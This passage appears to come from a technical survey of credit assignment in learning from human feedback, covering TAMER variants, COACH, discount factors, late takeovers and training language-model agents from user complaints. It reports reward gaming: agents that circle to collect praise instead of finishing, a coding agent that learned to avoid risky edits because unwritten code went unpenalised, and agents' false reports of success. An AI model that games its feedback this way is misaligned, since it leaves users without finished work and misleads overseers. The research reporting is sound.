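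Deep TAMER's main test used the Atari game Bowling. Several algorithms that learn from the score alone had reached only 35 to 70 of a possible 270 points, even after days of training. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. The average agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers trained an agent that played better than they did.

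Nine trainers also used the original TAMER on the same game, and their agents learned nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues think TAMER's linear model was too simple for images of the screen. They are probably right, but Deep TAMER also fitted the feedback differently and reused earlier feedback, so the comparison is weak evidence about how to divide credit.

### When the window is wrong

The second version of the Deep TAMER paper includes a small test of the window. Eight people trained agents on Bowling using a delay curve that Knox and Stone had given as an example, a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28. It rises quickly to a peak at 0.28 seconds and then falls away, much like the distributions of response times in the laboratory. Warnell and colleagues compared these agents with the ones trained by nine people using the flat window. (The paper starts the flat window at 0.2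 seconds in one place and 0.28 in another, which makes almost no difference.)

The flat window did better, although the gamma curve looks much more like a human reaction. This is because the ball takes time to roll down the lane, and trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell. Their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin it was about.

Working out where each rule puts its credit makes the result easy to understand:

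| Rule | Less than 1 s before the press | 1–2 s before | 2–4 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER in Mountain Car (flat, 0.2–0.6 s) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gamma curve in Bowling | 87% | 12% | under 1% |
| COACH trace for +1 and −1 | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| Deep TAMER in Bowling (flat, 0.2–4 s) | 21% | 26% | 53% |

The gamma curve gave less than 1% of the credit to the period that contained the throw. Nearly all the credit went to frames in which the ball was already rolling and the agent had little left to decide. The flat window also misplaced a lot of credit on those frames, but it gave more than half to the period that contained the throw.

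Warnell and colleagues tested only these two curves, in one game, with 17 people in two groups. Still, the difference in credit is large enough to make the result believable. It also shows that a designer choosing a window for a new task should find out what trainers wait to see, rather than measure only their reaction time. A trainer may respond half a second after the pins fall but three seconds after the throw.

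*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) seems at first to show the opposite, that a wrong delay model does little harm. The researchers simulated the human trainer so that they could control the delay exactly. In their main task, an agent had to find its way through an 8-by-8 grid maze. The simulated trainer gave +1 if a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 if it didn't. The feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one move late with probability 0.6 and two moves late with probability 0.1.

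They compared several ways of using the feedback. The simplest ignored the delay and added the feedback to the reward for whatever move the agent had just made. Without any delay, this beat DQN, a standard algorithm that learned only from the maze's rewards. With the delay, 70% of the feedback went to the wrong move, and the method did about as well as DQN. Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay could make feedback have "negative" effects, but the maze results they describe show only that the benefit disappeared.

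The DQN-TAMER algorithm used a deliberately wrong delay model, which treated delays of zero, one and two moves as equally likely. It still learned faster and performed better than the alternatives, including when feedback was rare or stopped after 30 episodes.

How wrong each model was helps reconcile the two studies. In the maze, equal shares always gave the right move a third of the credit, and the true probabilities would have raised that to only 46% on average. The shape was wrong, but the window covered every possible delay. In Bowling, the gamma curve gave almost no weight to the delays that mattered. A poor guess about which delays are most common seems to do little harm as long as the window includes the real ones.

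DQN-TAMER also had a safety net. It trained one model on the feedback and another on the maze's own rewards, and chose the action with the highest combined score:

$$\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s, a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s, a)$$

The two weights started out equal, but the weight on human feedback, $\alpha_h$, was multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halved after about 6,900 steps. The effect of any misplaced feedback therefore faded, while the maze's rewards kept correcting the policy. Deep TAMER didn't use such rewards, and it did particularly badly in the maze when feedback was infrequent. Arakawa and colleagues also don't report a run with the true delay probabilities, so we don't know how much the wrong delay model hurt performance.

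And the observer was a program that never waited to see what would happen, changed its pace, or reacted early. Arakawa and colleagues also demonstrated their system with a real person, whose facial expressions trained a small robot car to get through a maze. The car learned even though the software mistook positive expressions for negative ones, or the reverse, about 15% of the time. But the demonstration had no comparison group and didn't vary the delay model. The Bowling test, though small, is better evidence for human trainers.

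A wide window is therefore the safer choice when a designer doesn't know the delay, but it can also do harm that neither study measured. In Bowling, most of the extra frames probably did little harm because the agent had no important decision to make while the ball rolled. In a game where every frame matters, the same four-second window would spread each reaction over dozens of real decisions.

### Stretching the window over a whole task

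All of these methods need someone who watches and reacts within a few seconds of the action or its visible result. Knox and Stone recognised this at the start. Their list of problems for future work included tasks where the agent's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late.

The coding agent from the opening example has both problems. Suppose a person watches it live and objects as soon as the service fails at turn 41. A flat window has to cover 30 turns to include the wrong edit at turn 12, so each turn gets about 3% of the blame. A window that fades with age would be worse. With a decay of 0.95 per turn, the check at turn 41 would get more than four times as much blame as the edit that caused the failure.

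If the reviewer rejects the work the next day, the delay density has to stretch over many hours. If the agent's run takes an hour and the density falls off gradually, with an average delay of one day, the density changes by only about 4% during the run. A turn's share of the blame then depends almost entirely on how long the turn lasted, because TAMER's rule adds up the density over that time. If the wrong edit took 5 seconds and running the tests at turn 20 took 3 minutes, the tests would get about 36 times as much blame as the edit.

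Counting turns instead of seconds removes that distortion, but it gives each of the 60 turns about 1.7% of the blame. The wrong edit gets the same share as the sensible test run at turn 20 and the check at turn 41 that exposed the fault.

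## What a reaction says about an action

A credit window can help find the action a trainer was reacting to, but how much credit earlier actions should get depends on what the reaction means. Someone who presses "good" as a robot turns a corner might mean that turning was the right choice, that the robot has now achieved something, or that it is doing better than usual. A learner designed for the wrong meaning may count the same consequence several times or not at all.

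### Three readings of one press

Suppose the window has matched the feedback $f_t$ to the action $a_t$, which the agent took in situation $s_t$. TAMER reads the feedback as a label on that action, and its agent picks the action with the highest predicted label:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

Earlier actions get no credit. Knox and Stone (2010) justify this in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* by pointing out that trainers already consider an action's long-term effects.

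A standard reinforcement learning algorithm would read the feedback as a reward, and would rate an action by all the reward that follows it:

$$G_t = f_t + \gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later feedback. At $\gamma = 0.99$, feedback 69 steps later counts half as much as immediate feedback. At $\gamma = 0$, only immediate feedback counts, as in TAMER.

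COACH reads the feedback as a comparison with what the agent usually does, which is the advantage from the opening section:

$$f_t \approx Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

The superscript $\pi$ means that both values depend on the agent's current policy, which trainers can't see and have to estimate from the agent's behaviour. On this reading, the person has already worked out the credit, so the algorithm can use $f_t$ directly as $c_t$.

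An invented example shows how much these readings differ. A robot carrying a cup can either continue to the sink or stop. It continues, and the trainer presses +1. Because past praise was more enthusiastic, the robot's current estimate for continuing is 1.5. Its best next action has an estimated value of 2. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. For COACH, suppose the policy continues with probability 0.6 and the step size is 0.5.

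| Reading | Calculation | Effect of the press |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the action | The new target is 1 | The estimate falls from 1.5 towards 1 |
| Reward to add up | The new target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | The estimate rises from 1.5 towards 2.8 |
| Comparison with usual behaviour | The credit is +1 | The probability of continuing rises from 0.60 to about 0.69 |

Praise can lower TAMER's estimate of an action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot. They used many rapid reward presses to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with one press, it drove forward. The single press was a much weaker label than the earlier burst, so it lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for driving. Under COACH,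 by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

### Why adding up praise can stop an agent finishing

Adding up feedback causes a different problem, because the learner can collect rewards without finishing the task. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes an owner who tries to teach a dog to walk up a path and into the house by giving it a biscuit for every step towards the door. If the dog takes each biscuit to mean "that was right", it learns the route, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it learns to walk back and forth on the path and never goes in.

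The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each step towards the house earns 1, each step back earns 0, and the dog is one step from the door. Going in earns 1 and ends the task. Stepping back and forth forever earns

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

which is about 4.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. The owner can fix this by scolding the dog (−1) for each step back. Pacing then has a negative total and going in is the better choice. But the owner has to notice the problem and be willing to scold enough.

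People usually praise more than they criticise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed the records of several training studies. Of the 18 people who taught the agent Sophie to bake a cake, 16 gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when she performed worst. Among 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear 10 lines in a game, yet their trainers still mostly praised them.

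Knox and Stone call a repeatable loop with positive total reward a positive circuit. With $\gamma = 1$, repeating it forever gives an infinite return, which exceeds any finite reward for finishing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, repeating a loop that averages +0.5 per step gives a return of about 50.

This may be why designers chose low discount factors for human feedback. Researchers who program a reward function rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found values of 0.7 and 0.75 in several systems that learned from people. One system used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so feedback a second later counted about 13% as much as immediate feedback.

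### Two tests of the discount factor

Knox and Stone first reused the reward models that 19 people had produced by training TAMER agents in Mountain Car. They used each model as the reward function for a standard learning algorithm, which they trained for 4,000 episodes at each of several discount factors. An episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 agents finished with the worst possible score, never reaching the top in the final 500 episodes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did the same. The agents were still learning, because each one collected more predicted praise at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone watched five of the $\gamma = 1$ agents, and all five were going in circles.

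However, the trainers had been teaching agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and might have taught a more far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone ran a live experiment, recruiting online workers to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each move lasted about 0.8 seconds and the credit window was a quarter of a second, so the credit for a press could be spread over at most two moves.

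The agent used a new algorithm, VI-TAMER. It learned a reward model $\hat{R}_H$ in the same way as TAMER, and then repeatedly recalculated the value of every square:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\hat{R}_H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V(s')\right]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The algorithm was given these probabilities in advance. It updated all the squares about 40 times per move, so its behaviour was close to the best possible for the feedback it had received, and poor planning was unlikely to explain any failure.

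Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors until it reached the water five times or took 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 people remained, with 7 to 10 per group. Success fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose. Compared with $\gamma = 0$, a smaller proportion of agents reached the water all five times at $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006) and at $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03). Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

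Trainers did try to adapt. All ten people in the $\gamma = 0$ group gave more praise than criticism, while most of those in the 0.99 and 1 groups gave more criticism. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that only the punishment key worked. But avoiding every positive circuit is hard for a trainer, and half of the people who mostly criticised still left one somewhere in the grid.

### Learning from summed praise when the task doesn't end

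Finishing the task ends the praise, which discourages the robot from finishing. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, removed this disincentive by treating the robot's return to the start, after it reached the water, as another move in the same endless task.

Now every policy receives feedback forever, and its value depends on how much it receives per step. In the dog example, a dog that goes in and then starts again at the bottom of the path receives 1 on every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its discounted total is 10, compared with 4.7 for pacing. Adding the same amount to every reward, as a generous trainer might, no longer changes which policy is best.

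The experiment had 107 people after exclusions. VI-TAMER now learned about equally well at every discount factor below 1. The rate of complete success was highest at $\gamma = 0.99$, but not significantly higher than at the other values below 1. Knox and Stone describe this as the first success in learning from human reward while giving weight to long-term reward.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone tested the successfully trained agents from ten squares off the best route. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of 19 agents found the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route near the end, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with only one of 14 agents at $\gamma = 0.9$ and none at lower values. Labeling each action teaches an agent a route, while summed rewards can also teach it the goal. The off-route test is less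 clean, however, because the groups may have explored different squares during training.

VI-TAMER depended on knowing the map and updating all of it, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that planned only from the robot's current position. Even in the endless task, its median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. Unvisited squares started with a value of zero. Most feedback was positive, so familiar squares soon had higher values than unexplored ones, and the robot stayed where it had already received praise.

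Another experiment added a pit that the robot had to avoid. When the task ended at the pit or the water, the weaker planner succeeded more often than VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect this was because the weaker planner was worse at finding the positive circuits. Better planning can make behaviour worse when the objective is wrong. Knox and Stone recommended that practical systems use only immediate feedback, and left summed human rewards to further research.

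### Feedback that changes as the agent improves

TAMER assumes that an action deserves roughly the same label whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online workers who taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Participants moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats) after every step, so reaction time was not a factor.

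The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In its first two attempts it was bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good (it took the shortest allowed route). On the third attempt every dog took the detour. The researchers compared feedback on the first step of that attempt, which was identical in all three groups:

| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
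|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't, so no single label for the step could fit the feedback from all three groups.

But the feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing what it usually did, so its advantage was zero, yet it received clearly negative feedback. The good dog had got worse, so it should have received the harshest feedback, but its feedback wasn't distinguishable from the alright dog's. Perhaps people compare behaviour with the correct route as well as with past behaviour, or get impatient when a dog repeats a mistake. The paper doesn't report the number of participants, and the comparison is based on one step in one small task.

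Feedback based on the advantage does match some sensible ways of teaching. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. When the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5 and deserves criticism. The best action's advantage falls from about +10 to 0 as it becomes a habit, so a trainer can stop praising it.

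The TurtleBot's trainer used these strategies deliberately. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours, such as following the ball, but tended to forget earlier lessons and needed the same feedback again. It failed to learn to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, because learning about the cylinder had damaged what it had learned about the ball. COACH didn't have these problems, but the trainer was an expert, so its success isn't evidence that most people teach that way.

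### When the learner assumes the wrong reading

Ho and colleagues compared a learner that maximises rewards with one that treats rewards as messages about the right behaviour. Across three sets of experiments, including one in which people taught both kinds of learner interactively, people had a strong bias towards giving feedback that suited the learner that treats rewards as messages. This is good evidence against adding up human feedback like an ordinary reward, but it doesn't decide between TAMER and COACH, since both treat feedback as a comment on behaviour.

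An earlier experiment by Knox and Stone supports this. In the 2010 paper, they tried eight ways of combining a trained model of human feedback with Mountain Car's reward, using models from two trainers, one typical and one the best of 19. The most effective method added the model's prediction only when the agent chose an action, with a weight that faded over time, much as DQN-TAMER did later. Its long-term value estimates therefore came from the task's reward alone. Adding the prediction to the reward, again with a fading weight, also helped. Using the feedback to measure how good each situation was had the least effect, which suggests that the trainers had been comparing actions. However, they had been training TAMER agents and may have adapted to them.

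Adding up feedback isn't always harmful. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed a version of COACH that lets each reaction affect every earlier action in the episode. If the feedback really is the advantage, the algorithm still learns correctly, because later advantages average out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t\right] = 0 \quad \text{for } k > 0$$

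On average, the agent's later actions are exactly as good as its usual ones, so counting them adds noise but no bias. There is also a proof that the algorithm works when feedback is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. It assumes a correct agent can keep receiving approvals forever, so it doesn't cover the example of the dog at the door.

The opposite mistake is to treat a real reward as a label. If a trainer gives no feedback until the robot reaches the water and then presses +1, TAMER learns that the last move was good but learns nothing about the 18 moves before it. In a simulated grid, Shah and colleagues found that TAMER did poorly when the feedback was each step's immediate reward, while algorithms that added up rewards did well.

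Whether summing feedback is safe also depends on its zero point. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines feedback that compares each action with the best possible one. The best action then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop of actions can have a positive total and summing the scores does no harm.

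Learning such scores from people is harder. A common method asks which of two equally long clips of behaviour is better, and adding 0.1 to the score of every step, or subtracting it, wouldn't change any of those answers. But adding 0.1 could make a loop's total score positive, so that the agent gains by repeating it, and subtracting 0.1 could make the agent rush to finish. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, with a program supplying the preferences. In 75 of them, adding up the scores gave a different result from choosing the highest-scoring action. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of the 75. Fine-tuning of chat models usually avoids the problem by crediting each response only with its own score, which amounts to $\gamma = 0$.

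When people watch an agent live, the safer default is to treat their feedback as a comment on the action and not add it up. But this relies on the trainer seeing the consequences in time. Suppose someone watching the coding agent presses +1 at turn 12, because the edit looks sensible, and −1 at turn 41, when the service fails. If each press applies only to the turn it answered, the wrong edit gets +1 and the check that exposed it gets −1. Adding up the feedback with a per-turn discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ lowers the edit's total to about +0.25, but it also gives −0.81 to the sensible test run at turn 20, which drew no reaction.

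## Corrections that come after the mistake

A supervisor who sees a robot going wrong can take the controls, and someone working with a coding agent can object in words. Unlike a score, either correction can show the learner what to do instead. But people often correct late, and when they do, the timing of the correction is a poor guide to when the mistake happened.

### What a late takeover teaches

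Many robots learn from takeovers by imitation. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 method by Kelly and colleagues, the robot acts by itself until a supervising expert takes control, and the expert hands control back when it is safe. Training then adjusts the policy to copy the expert:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t \in E} \left\| \pi(s_t) - a^*_t \right\|^2$$

$E$ is the set of steps at which the expert was in control, and $a^*_t$ is the expert's action at step $t$. The robot's own steps don't appear in the sum, so its mistakes get no credit, positive or negative.

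This does little harm if the expert takes over at once. But suppose a car starts to drift at step 100 and the expert grabs the wheel at step 130, just before it leaves the road. The demonstration shows how to brake and steer from the edge of the road, but not how to correct a car that has only begun to drift, because the expert wasn't driving then. After training, the car may recover well from the edge and still drift just as often.

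Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much late takeovers hurt a policy in Humanoid, a simulation of a jointed human-like body. They trained HG-DAgger on data sets of equal size that differed in how late the takeovers came. Average reward fell from 4165 with short delays to 3714 with medium ones and 3343 with long ones. Any robustness the policy gained from seeing more recoveries was too small to make up for the loss. The expert was a program, because people find the body too hard to control.

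### Working back from the takeover

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), by Spencer and colleagues, labels the steps in a short window before a takeover as bad and the rest as good. With a five-step window, steps 125 to 129 of the drift would be labeled bad and the 25 steps before them good. A 30-step window would cover the whole drift, but when a takeover was prompt, it would also label a lot of good driving as bad.

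Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), starts from an assumption about why experts step in. The expert keeps a rough running total of recent errors and takes over when it passes a threshold:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} C^*(s_i, a_i) > m$$

Here $C^*$ is the error the expert sees in one action, $w$ is the number of past steps the expert considers, and $m$ is the error the expert will tolerate. Suppose each drifting step adds 0.1 of error and $w$ is 30. An attentive expert with $m = 1$ takes over at the 11th drifting step, and a distracted one with $m = 3$ at the 31st.

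Nobody can report $C^*$ for every step, but people usually know afterwards roughly how late they were. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask the expert to rate each takeover on a four-level scale:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | It has made a serious mistake, such as one that will cause a crash within 10 steps |
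| 3 | The run will end unless the expert acts immediately |
| 4 | The agent has crashed, or the expert can no longer prevent it |

The expert can give these ratings after all the driving is over. The ratings can be used to compare segments of driving, though they don't identify the step where the trouble began. A segment that ended in a takeover must contain more error than the expert would tolerate, and a quiet segment, one without a takeover, must contain less. A level-3 takeover segment is therefore worse than a quiet segment from a time when the expert's tolerance was 3 or lower. A level-1 takeover segment can't be ranked against a quiet segment from a time when the tolerance was 3, because a distracted expert may have let worse driving pass.

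The method then trains a network to predict a cost $C(s,a)$ for each action that agrees with these rankings. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, which converts the difference between two totals into the probability that one segment $\sigma_i$ is worse than another, $\sigma_j$:

$$P(\sigma_i \text{ is worse}) = \frac{e^{\sum_t C(s_{i,t},\, a_{i,t})}}{e^{\sum_t C(s_{i,t},\, a_{i,t})} + e^{\sum_t C(s_{j,t},\, a_{j,t})}}$$

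If the predicted totals are 3 and 2, the probability is 0.73. When the takeover segment was worse, training raises this probability by increasing the predicted cost of every action in that segment and lowering it for every action in the other.

A single comparison adjusts the cost of every step in a segment equally, so it can't identify the step at fault. Many comparisons can separate the steps, because steady driving appears in both kinds of segment and the adjustments to its cost largely cancel, while drifting appears mostly before takeovers and its cost keeps rising. As with TAMER's blended error, two actions that always occur together still can't be told apart.

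Like other comparisons of equally long clips, these rankings do not determine the zero point, so Zhu and colleagues add a second training signal that helps to set it. They add random errors to the expert's actions and train the network to predict a cost equal to the size of each error. They then train the policy to imitate the expert where the expert was driving and to choose low-cost actions everywhere, including the steps before a takeover.

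### Results with human drivers

People supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks. On Highway, the agent had to get as far as possible through traffic on a four-lane road:

| Method | Average distance | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| People compare pairs of segments directly | 513 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Random errors added to expert actions, no comparisons | 381 | 84% |
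| EIL | 130 | 100% |

Zhu and colleagues tried several windows for EIL, and the version in the table treats only states outside a 30-step window as good. It still drove fastest and crashed every time. They think late takeovers made its cost estimates too optimistic, because EIL counted uncorrected mistakes as good driving.

LfDI's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On a roundabout, it completed 72% of runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, it completed about as many runs as HG-DAgger (51% against 52%) but crashed less often (40% against 45%). Highway also had by far the most takeovers, more than 2,200. In Humanoid, with only 150 takeovers by the simulated expert, LfDI's average reward was 3863, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger and 2433 for EIL.

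The experts' lateness ratings matter a lot. The researchers had asked experts to aim for a target tolerance level, which rose as the agent improved. When they used these target levels as labels instead of the experts' own ratings, the Highway distance fell from 928 to 706 and the crash rate rose from 34% to 58%. This was still better than any other method, so even a rough idea of how late the takeover came helps.

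But the same instructions mean that some of the corrections were late on purpose. Experts also missed some mistakes unintentionally and sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover, but a real supervisor's delays might be less regular. The method also ignores any error more than $w$ steps old.

### Comparing moments instead of scoring them

The Bradley-Terry formula can also make live scores more consistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the continuous scores that 50 people had given to the agents in GUIDE. The same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen suggest that people praise exploration early and expect results later, so a model that predicts the raw scores learns from contradictory labels.

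Their method takes ten scored clips at a time, covering five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins, but scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. If a trainer becomes stricter between the second minute and the eighth, this has little effect on how two clips from the same five seconds compare. Removing either the five-second limit or the ties made the agents perform worse.

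Comparing clips doesn't correct for reaction delay, though. The clips are about half a second apart, so a score that comes one second late is assigned to a clip two places after the right one, and the comparison may favor the wrong clip.

Ji and Chen used the resulting reward models to continue training agents after people stopped giving feedback. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on GUIDE's cognitive tests, the agents beat GUIDE's in all three games. With feedback from all 50, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's at finding treasure. A second version let the 50 people's models vote on each pair and used the average vote as the label. This version did best in both groups, and in the two maze games it beat agents trained on expert-designed rewards.

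Every agent in the voting version used judgments from all 50 people, so that version's success is evidence for pooling judgments as much as for comparing clips. Pooling can average out one person's erratic timing, but not a delay that everyone shares.

### When the correction is a message

People correct language-model agents by writing to them. Most methods that train on these messages credit each one to whatever the model did just before it.

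Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and then ask how likely it would have been to write each token of its previous response. The credit for token $y_i$ is the change in its log-probability:

$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the model's probability for the token given only the conversation up to that point, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability given the user's next message as well. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less likely, so they get negative credit. A token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 gets a credit of −1.6.

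The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback, which raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%. In their examples, the method assigned almost no credit when the user changed the subject, which is a useful safeguard. But if the user complains after the eighth response about something in the third, the method can only adjust the eighth. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) uses the next message in much the same way, along with a running set of guesses about the user's preferences.

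*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gives a judge model each action together with the user reply or tool output that followed. The judge scores the action +1, 0 or −1 and, if the reply contains a usable correction, writes a short hint. Training then moves the agent's response on that turn towards what it would have written with the hint. The agent learned the preferences of three simulated users, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens, in about ten sessions each. Any violation of these preferences was visible in the agent's latest response, so it was safe to credit the user's feedback to that response.

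A harder test comes from Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. Their agents handled customer-service tasks and often used several tools between two user messages. The method gives all the actions in such a segment the same reaction credit and adds it to the credit for the final result:

$$A = A^{\text{result}} + 0.5\, A^{\text{reaction}}$$

A confirmation or a requested piece of information counts as +1, and a challenge or request for clarification as −1. The method then compares each reaction with those at the same point in other attempts at the task. To find out whether timing mattered, the researchers also trained one agent with every reaction moved by one segment and another with random reactions:

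| Credit from reactions | Average success, all nine domains | Success on telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| To the segment just before | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Moved by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| None, final result only | 34.7% | 30.3% |

Moving the credit by one segment erased the benefit. Each row is a single training run, but the method also beat training on the final result alone in all three repeated runs at each of two model sizes. Telecom tasks suit the method especially well because the user tries each instruction on a phone and immediately reports what happened. When the important work happens inside tools, the user may not see whether it was right.

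A language model played every user and privately labelled its own reactions for the training procedure, but real complaints don't come with such labels. Zhao and colleagues describe the link between a reaction and the segment before it as an assumption, not as proof that the segment caused the reaction.

### Complaints about something further back

Real developers often refer to things from much earlier in a session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 20,574 sessions with coding agents. The model read whole sessions, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only given an instruction in turn 3. The final set contained 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent did. In 27% of them, the model couldn't determine even the general kind of cause, such as an unclear instruction or acting too soon. That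 share was about half for episodes involving faulty code, and also about half for those involving false reports of success.

*SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of real coding sessions, divides objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. A developer who undoes the last edit has probably identified the problem, but a report that the service won't connect describes only a symptom. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. Blaming only the latest edit each time would miss the agent's unchecked assumption behind all of them.

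A later correction doesn't always mean the earlier action was a mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They used a model to filter real complaints, and it classified only 48% of them as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Penalising the original recipe would teach the assistant to guess a preference the user hadn't mentioned.

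Researchers also disagree about how much models can learn from these messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of complaints improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way researchers measure improvement. In their tests on real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. Yet when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, a model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. However, a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with human labels.

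Users can make the mistake much easier to find by saying where it is, as the simulated users do in the mathematics tests of *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). For cases where users don't, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) calculates how likely each earlier interpretation is to be wrong. It uses these probabilities to repair conversations, not to train models.

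Their assistant records how it interpreted each exchange as a rule that excludes some possibilities. When the user rejects a proposal, the method estimates the probability $b(x)$ that the user wanted each remaining option $x$. It then adds up the probability of everything that interpretation $i$ excluded:

$$\text{blame}_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

The term $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the interpretation allows $x$ and 0 if it excludes it. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a traveller wants a direct flight that leaves before 6 p.m. and costs under $300. After a rejection, it estimates a 60% chance that the traveller wants a cheap direct evening flight, 30% a direct morning flight at $350, and 10% a cheap evening flight with a stop. The blame is then 0.7 for the departure time, 0.3 for the price and 0.1 for the direct route. These add up to more than 1 because several interpretations can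 be wrong at once.

At the highest error rate in a test with planted errors, the method ranked a wrong interpretation first in 74% of failed conversations, compared with 63% for the best alternative. When it is unsure, it can ask the user to confirm an interpretation, which is impossible when training on old logs. It also needs a list of everything the user might want, which nobody could write for most coding tasks.

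A mistake is easier to correct once the faulty turn is known. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training procedure inserts a reminder of the available tools at that turn and updates the model for that turn only. In this case an error message identifies the faulty turn, but a user's complaint may not.

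Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1% and that the agent's edits survived 2.3% more often. It doesn't explain how complaints are matched to turns. At one point the agent learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

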